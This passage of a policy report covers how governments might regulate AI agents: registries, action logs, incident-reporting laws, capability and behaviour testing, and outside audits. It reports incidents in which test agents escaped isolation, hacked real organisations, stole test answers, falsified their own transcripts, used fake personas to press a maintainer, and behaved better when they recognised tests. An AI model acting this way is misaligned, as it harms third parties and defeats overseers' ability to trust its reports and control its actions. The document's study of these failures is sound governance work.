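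The register of agents would be public, and its main purpose would be accountability. Suppose the travel agent signs a contract with a hotel for 20 rooms and then fails to pay. The hotel needs to know whom to sue. Company law solves this problem for corporations with a public record of someone who can receive legal papers, so nobody has to track down the shareholders. Hadfield wants a similar record linking each agent to a responsible person or business. Private registers could cover their own members, but only a public one would help a third party who had never joined. If people had to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, a government could also shut out agents that broke the rules.

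For any of this to work, an agent must be able to prove its identity, and few could at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents they studied published stable identifying details that a website could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm who sent them. Companies have a reason to hide their agents, because websites can block the ones they recognise. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity after objecting that Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

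Identification also reduces users' privacy. If the traveller's agent used the same identifier everywhere, airlines, hotels and insurers could combine their records and learn that the person booking a flight had also been looking for a clinic. The comparison with corporations points to a less intrusive design, in which the public entry would name the company that runs the agent, and that company would reveal the user only when a court ordered it to. The agent could also show each website a different identifier. These measures would hide the traveller from the airline, but not from the company running the agent or a government that demanded the company's records.

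### Logs of what an agent did

Registration shows who is behind an agent but not what the agent did. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) compares using an AI agent to hiring a person, who knows more about the delegated task than the employer does. Employers usually address this by monitoring the work, but Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring will be enough for AI agents, partly because nobody can interpret their decisions. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activity visible. In his earlier article for AI Frontiers, he described systems that would trace an action to a particular agent, detect harmful actions and allow some of them to be reversed.

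An action log is the simplest part of such a system. The company running the agent records every tool the agent uses, every payment it makes and every approval it receives. The user can read the log, and a regulator can ask for it when something goes wrong. An investigator could then tell whether the travel agent misunderstood a request or a booking tool returned the wrong price. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents showed users detailed traces of their actions. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit.

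Logs can be wrong, too. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, some of them falsified their own transcripts, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The logging software therefore has to run where the agent can't alter it. Complete logs would also contain passport scans and private emails, so keeping them for years gives thieves a new target. A government could limit this risk by requiring companies to delete routine logs quickly and keep only those connected with an incident.

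### Reporting incidents

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts events that could have caused harm but didn't as incidents. Existing laws are mostly narrower. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, originally differed from California's SB 53, but amendments in March 2026 closely aligned the two, according to the privacy association IAPP. The accounting firm KPMG has compared both with a similar law in Illinois.

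| Law | Who receives a developer's report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| RAISE Act (New York) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| AI Act (EU), for the most capable models | AI Office | "Without undue delay" |

In California, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Under section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, an ordinary report need only give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of a model. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. It can pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies.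 The public cannot request the reports, but the office must publish anonymised totals every year, starting on 1 January 2027.

Most of what went wrong in 2026 fell outside these duties or was not clearly covered by them. SB 53 covers the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if someone dies or is injured. A third category of incident requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth and last covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

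OpenAI reported that breach to the EU, but Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, warns against concluding that the European rules work well. The AI Act counts "serious harm to property" as a serious incident, but "property" there seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission has said that serious cybersecurity breaches also count, but its guidance is not binding. It is also unclear how far the reporting duty covers models a developer uses only internally.

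A second case shows the effect of this uncertainty. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not filed a formal report. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers and the companies involved. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

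The Institute for Law & AI has recommended changes to SB 53. Developers would have to report near misses and observable events, such as a model carrying out an autonomous cyberattack or escaping the developer's controls, even if no one was harmed. The Office of Emergency Services could add new categories of incident without waiting for the legislature, compel testimony and examine the systems involved. These changes would address the law's main weakness, which is that it leaves out some incidents, so its short reporting deadline doesn't apply to them.

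A broader definition would bring in many more reports, however. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents at the leading developers. At an hour each, 20,000 reports would take about 11 people a year just to read. A regulator could ask for monthly totals of minor events and full reports only of serious ones, but it would still have to define which events are serious, and that can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of what companies must report.

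Companies may also report less if they expect punishment. In aviation, people who report certain mistakes receive some protection from sanctions, and Herbosch suggests that the EU could offer AI developers similar protection. The difficulty is protecting honest reporting without letting a company escape responsibility for serious negligence by reporting it first.

### Sandboxes and testbeds

Disclosure gives governments information that companies already have, but to learn what nobody knows yet, governments need to watch agents at work. Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* recommends monitoring, sandboxes and testbeds as a first step, before prescriptive rules. In sandboxes and testbeds, companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. For example, a travel company might let its agent book real trips for 500 volunteers, with a spending limit, while officials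 record how often it buys the wrong ticket.

The partnership, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, wrote when technical problems were still limiting the use of agents, and it saw the delay as a chance to prepare. Much of that chance has gone now that agents like Dots are mass-market products. Sandboxes can still help with uses that remain rare, such as agents that negotiate with one another. But volunteers who know officials are watching may be more careful than ordinary customers, and a small trial can miss rare failures. An agent that makes a disastrous purchase once in 10,000 trips would probably complete a trial of 500 trips without making one.

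### When disclosure replaces action

Some critics worry that governments will settle for disclosure because it is the easiest thing to pass. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Legislators who have passed a transparency law may feel they have dealt with the subject. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, calls the law a critical first step but argues that California still has to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

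California has already begun to revisit SB 53. After the Hugging Face breach, an executive order required state agencies to recommend a broader definition of a reportable incident. This supports the idea that evidence leads to better rules, but the evidence came from OpenAI's public disclosure of the breach, not from SB 53's mandatory reports. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that the state's attorney general opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company to learn more. A less open company might not have disclosed the breach, leaving the state with nothing to investigate.

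A government that starts with disclosure therefore also needs the legal power to ask follow-up questions and staff who can read the reports. Some of the staff have to start before the first reports arrive, to write the forms and decide which incidents must be reported. KPMG's comparison of the state laws includes one way to pay for them, charging large developers a share of the cost of running the system.

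## Starting with tests of what agents can and will do

Disclosure rules can make a developer publish its test results, but only if somebody has run a useful test. A law might forbid the release of any agent that can break into a bank's computers and require closer supervision of agents that ignore their users' limits. An inspector could not apply that law without a way to find out what a particular agent can do and how it tends to behave. People who would start with testing conclude that governments should develop ways to measure these things before writing rules that rely on the measurements.

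Capability and behaviour need nearly opposite tests. To measure capability, testers give the agent good tools, switch off its safeguards and push it as hard as they can, because a criminal might do the same. To measure behaviour, they imitate ordinary use and watch what the agent does unprompted. For example, testers might order the travel agent to get past an airline's fraud checks to measure its capability, but to measure its behaviour they would ask only for a cheap ticket and record whether it tried to get past the checks anyway. An agent that fails a capability test might still succeed with better tools, so its score is a minimum estimate of what it can do.

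### From a task to a score

The best-known capability measure for agents is the time horizon, developed by the non-profit METR. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR begins with self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the model a set of tools, adjusts the setup on a small group of practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, for example by satisfying the automatic marker without doing the work. The process takes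 at least one or two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. It gives the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time *t*:

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, since the probability is one half when *t* equals *h*, and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the agent completes 12-hour tasks half the time but reaches 80% only on tasks of three hours or less. An evaluator could therefore report a time horizon of 12 hours or three hours from the same runs, depending on the success rate chosen.

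A travel company would care about the more demanding figure, because it can't use an agent that gets half its bookings wrong. A criminal can try again after a failure, but this helps only on tasks the agent sometimes completes. When METR tested an agent running on GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon, the agent always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could not have raised its success rate much beyond two thirds. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time.

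The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they would take a person, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work unattended. When agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than a person would. The person used for comparison is new to the project, such as a freelancer, and would need longer than an experienced employee.

### Recent scores and their uncertainty

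In early 2026 METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

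METR released new measurements on 20 November, using longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities agents need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Agents remain weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

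Much of the uncertainty comes from a shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. In an analysis published in March, METR (2026) found that the choice of tasks alone often leaves a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction.

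The trend is more reliable than any single score. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

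Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These were projections rather than METR's own measurements, but a regulator who used such projections to predict when agents will replace researchers could be years early. The error is probably smaller for hacking, where it is immediately clear whether an attempt worked, as it is on an automatically scored benchmark.

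### From a score to a rule

An if-then commitment names a capability and the safeguard that a developer must have in place if tests show that a model has it. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Holden Karnofsky, 2024) sets out the idea and gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what to do if it does. A developer whose models never gain the capability doesn't have to pay for the safeguard.

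People who agree on this can still disagree about evidence. Suppose a law requires tighter security for any model with a 50% time horizon of 24 hours. METR's best estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, below the threshold, but the upper end of the confidence interval was above it. If horizons double every four months, the rate that Newsroom America reports, and the interval stays in proportion, the upper end crosses the threshold about ten months before the best estimate does, and the lower end crosses nearly five months after. Unless the law specifies how sure testers must be, the tighter security could be delayed by more than a year.

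Safeguards also take time to build. If the security work takes eight months and horizons double every four months, the developer has to start it when the best estimate reaches six hours, a quarter of the threshold. An if-then rule therefore needs an earlier warning level, and regular tests between releases to detect when a model reaches it.

In May 2025, Anthropic could not establish whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in Anthropic's voluntary policy. Because it could not rule this out, it applied the stronger safeguards.

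### Tests that reached real systems

Between July and October 2026, developers and a government institute disclosed that agents undergoing cybersecurity tests had attacked real organisations.

| Who ran or commissioned the tests | What happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents left an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face | 16 and 21 July |
| Anthropic | Claude models gained access to outside systems in four incidents | 30 July and 9 September |
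| UK AI Security Institute | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, some aimed at real people | 4 August |
| Meta | A model entered another company's systems | August |
| Google | Gemini entered the systems of three companies | September |

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable model that it used only internally. It had switched off some safeguards and cut the test environment off from the internet. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* how the agents found a way out and then broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. OpenAI's technical report describes the actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tasks. There had been warnings in May, when agents used an internal system to communicate with one another, and in early July, when they caused an outage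 there. METR has since published an independent investigation.

Anthropic told the models in its cybersecurity tests that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The company disclosed three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a wider search later found a fourth, from January. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records.

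Anthropic at first regarded these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had inferred too much about the models' beliefs from their statements. It now attributes the attacks to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

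The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access, and its *Incident Report* says they took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. In the most serious case, the agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and created fake people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped the tests within about an hour, and investigators found no resulting harm. Some of the tasks were faulty and seemed impossible to solve by permitted means, but the agent also broke the limits in runs where it had what it needed.

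Meta and Google later confirmed incidents of their own, as CNN reported in August and *The Indian Express* in September.

The incidents are unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, though Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that some commentators wondered whether they were. Hugging Face reported the break-in five days before OpenAI identified itself as the source, and UK AISI, which sells no AI models, published an account of its own mistakes. But the incidents support narrower conclusions than the headlines suggested. All the agents were working on hacking tasks, most with safeguards switched off, and UK AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

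### Asking a model and watching it

After the incident, UK AISI's researchers tested how much evidence it would take to stop Mythos 5 from attacking (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full record of the work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue with a simulator standing in for the internet. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules or would harm anyone.

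After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet with 16 edits it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. Even so, a regulator who relied on interviews with a model would have judged it far too favourably.

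The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it identified the simulation too often for them to trust the results. The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI's November 2026 report on its safety tests of GPT-6.2 Astra (the model's "system card"), quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes more signs of test awareness than before.

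According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models behave better because of better training or because they have become better at noticing tests. Anthropic has some evidence for training. When it added more exercises in good conduct, models showed less biased reasoning on a test that it had kept out of the training. But in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so those runs don't show what the models would have done on the real internet.

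Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count misconduct as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation while it was attacking real people. Good conduct deserves less weight when a model has recognised the test, because the model may behave differently elsewhere. It is therefore easier to justify imposing a restriction after a bad result than lifting one after a good result.

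### Changing products and worn-out tests

A test result applies to a model with particular tools and safeguards. Anthropic ran its tests without the automatic checks in its coding product, and found that those checks would have blocked two of the three main incidents. The results are therefore better evidence about the model than about the product a customer would buy. A good result can also go out of date when a company gives its agent a new power, such as the use of a payment card, and the regulator would then need a new test.

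Tests also become outdated. SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs for AI to fix, was for a time a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on it. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions. METR enlarged its own collection of tasks in January, but by May the tasks were too easy to give reliable measurements of the best models. A law that specified either test would soon have relied on scores that were no longer useful. Legislators could instead name a body to choose the tests and replace them as needed.

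### Securing the test site first

Given the 2026 incidents, governments should set security standards for the places where dangerous tests are run before they require those tests. Measuring hacking ability means running capable agents with safeguards off, so a government that orders every frontier developer to do it before setting such standards may cause the accidents it wants to prevent. The standards have to cover contractors as well, since a single outside partner had built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents.

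UK AISI has drawn up changes that could form the core of such a standard. Staff must justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. Software will monitor agents as they work and block actions outside the rules. Staff will check beforehand that each task has a permitted solution, since an agent may be more likely to look for a forbidden solution if no permitted one exists. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the environment must prevent harm from agents "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

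None of this requires a long delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the company's first disclosure, describes stronger monitoring and new requirements for outside partners. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents.

Isolation makes behaviour harder to study, because an agent can more easily recognise a sealed imitation of the internet as a test. Testers can accept this when they measure capability, since they want to know what the agent can do when it tries. To learn how agents behave, they also need to watch them do real work under supervision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that a 24-hour review before Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely did not reveal the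 model's most worrying behaviour, which appeared only later, in monitored internal use. The institute still considers testing before release necessary, but would shift the main effort to staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

### Whether to wait for better tests

Critics of a testing-first policy worry that the tests will never be good enough, so a government that waits for a settled science of evaluation could wait indefinitely. Developers can always object that a measurement is too uncertain, and they will often be right when confidence intervals are as wide as the one for Opus 4.6. By the time testers have improved the method, a new generation of agents has outgrown it.

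Supporters reply that a rule can't be enforced if nobody can measure compliance. This is true of rules about what an agent can do or how it behaves. If a law bans "dangerously autonomous" agents and nobody has defined a test, a developer can say that its product complies and an inspector can't show otherwise. But many useful rules don't depend on such tests. An inspector can already check whether a company keeps logs, whether a user can stop an agent, and whether a test site has an open connection to the internet, so governments have no reason to delay those rules while the tests improve.

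For rules that do depend on capability, much of the delay comes from making the regulator prove that a model is dangerous. A law could instead apply safeguards whenever testing cannot rule out a dangerous capability, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Developers would then have a reason to pay for better tests, because uncertainty would cost them money. Some harmless models would carry expensive safeguards, which small companies would find hardest to afford, so this rule makes most sense for frontier models and severe harms. It also depends on tests that can rule out a danger. Testers can come close to this for a capability if they try hard enough to elicit it, but they can't yet do it for behaviour when the model detects that it is being observed.

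## Building the capacity for outside audits

Developers usually test their own models, and they can lose money if the results are bad. An outside auditor can question their conclusions and check what they did when a model failed.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered the danger of AI automating AI research. METR saw a private version and a large amount of unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. After reviewing the February edition, METR (2026) had published both its original review and an updated one, which covered changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

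Outside testers mostly used to see a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before the public gets it. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent its staff use. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that no test of the finished model could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

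### What auditors need

An audit needs a standard to check against, access to the evidence, trained auditors who are independent of the company, and somebody with the power to act on the findings.

The standard is the hardest to supply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because developers seldom make structured claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that the model learned during training to do well on those tests.

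Her objection applies to some audits more than others. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) distinguishes compliance (whether a developer follows its published safety framework) from adequacy (whether the framework is good enough). An auditor can already check whether a developer monitors all of its internal agents, if the developer has clearly promised to. Nobody can yet say with much confidence how much monitoring is enough. But a compliance audit achieves little if the developer can rewrite the promise. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped such promises in the past two years.

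Access matters because an outsider who can only send prompts to a model, as a customer does, learns little about it. Hadfield points out that such a tester can't tell how often real users send similar prompts, which filters shaped the answer, or whether the company later changed the model. Carmakers can hide less because a regulator can buy a car and crash-test it.

Trained people and the money to pay them are both scarce. In late 2025, METR (2025) announced a new programme of risk assessments and said that each of its main programmes could use about $5 million in 2026. At the top salary METR was offering, $340,000, that would pay for fewer than 15 people and leave nothing for computing.

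### The first embedded evaluators

Outside auditors' access improved quickly in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

METR was the first outside evaluator to work inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, presents the arrangement as a way to be accountable without publishing information that would help criminals or competitors. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent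 chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The first results came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment where they would most want to check it. Cotra had warned about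 relying on opaque judgment in this way six weeks earlier.

Redaction had been much lighter in a pilot that METR ran in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from the exceptions it marks, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The difference may come from the subject, since how much AI speeds up a company's research is an especially valuable secret. If so, auditors will have to hold back the most evidence on one of the questions that worry people most.

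OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four outside organisations.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what staff say |
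| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | At first, that one run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; may publish nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

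Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. OpenAI also decides whether to grant the team's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can tell readers if the redactions affected its conclusions. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

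The restriction on internal models is serious. OpenAI used one of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in only internally. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators have to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee it has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

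Talking to staff helps auditors because employees often know about a problem before it appears in any document an auditor would think to request. On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor who can speak only to approved employees might never meet the people who gave such warnings.

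Apollo negotiated one protection that other auditors should copy. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something that Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency". They let readers know where evidence is missing.

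### The White House accord

Embedded evaluation is part of a wider set of promises. On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

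1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
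4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers, receives their reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

In principle, each layer can catch failures in the ones before it. If executives ignore a warning from the internal team, an outside auditor can take it to the board committee. The auditor must first hear about the warning, which is another reason to let auditors speak freely to staff.

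The accord sets no deadline for any of this and no penalty for failing to do it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories will meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices, so the companies under audit will help write the standard that auditors use. The accord also makes directors of the audited company responsible for acting on an auditor's findings, and they may have to choose between fixing a problem and releasing a profitable model on time.

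The commitment to an outside auditor is loose enough that it could cover arrangements as different as METR's work at Anthropic and Transluce's six-week pilot. OpenAI presents its pilots as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible, even though they fall short of what Altman promised on 12 September. The accord also has little to do with businesses that use agents, such as the travel company, unless they train their own frontier models.

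### Government examiners first

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, is a plan for giving somebody outside the company the power to act. It covers only developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks, and audits would develop in three phases:

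- In phase one, government examiners do all the work. One team tests models, while another examines safety practices continuously, much as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks.
- In phase two, the developer also chooses one government-accredited private verifier for each area of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. Government examiners continue to examine the same areas.
- In phase three, two private verifiers examine each area. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

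ARI would have the government do the audits first because there is no healthy private market yet, and the plan would still work if one never developed. The work would move to private verifiers one area at a time, and only after an official certified, against fixed criteria, that enough of them existed. ARI expects the government to run short of examiners' time before it runs short of skill, as developers, models and areas of risk multiply. Even in phase three, government examiners would do a share of the work in every area, so that they could repeat a verifier's checks and keep their own skills current. They would always decide whether a framework was adequate, and only the government could impose penalties.

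Developers would pay fees into a fund, which the regulator would use to pay the verifiers. No verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Verifiers and government teams would rotate and face restrictions on taking jobs at the companies they examine. If two examinations of the same developer differed markedly, the regulator would investigate. Verifiers could have some protection from lawsuits while the government was checking the same area, but they would lose it as their own work became the main safeguard.

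Phase one depends on hiring, which the EU's AI Office has found difficult at public-sector pay. ARI suggests using the special pay and hiring powers of a national laboratory. That might make hiring somewhat easier, but the government would still be recruiting from the same small group of people as METR, Apollo and the developers. The plan would also work better in a country that already had proper reporting, because incident reports and whistleblowers can trigger an extra examination.

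### Competing private auditors

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would rely on private expertise from the start. In their "regulatory markets", the government would decide which outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to work out how to achieve them. For example, it might require that a model not make it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than it is without AI. Each private regulator would develop its own tests and technical rules, and every developer would have to sign up with one regulator and follow its rules. The government would consider a developer in good standing if its private regulator did.

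Competition is supposed to bring in money and talent. Private regulators could raise investment and profit from inventing cheaper and better ways to check AI systems, including AI that monitors other AI. The government would check whether each regulator's customers were achieving the required outcomes and could suspend its licence if they weren't. Having several private regulators makes that threat believable because developers could switch to another one, though they would need to be able to take their data with them. Hadfield contrasts this system with FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. FINRA has no competitors, and some critics say it has come to resemble a government agency.

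A market of private regulators suits failures that are frequent and easy to count. A government could compare how often AI travel agents under two regulators make payments their users didn't authorise. The same comparison wouldn't work for biological attacks, because even a bad regulator would probably go years without a disaster. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which would take much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

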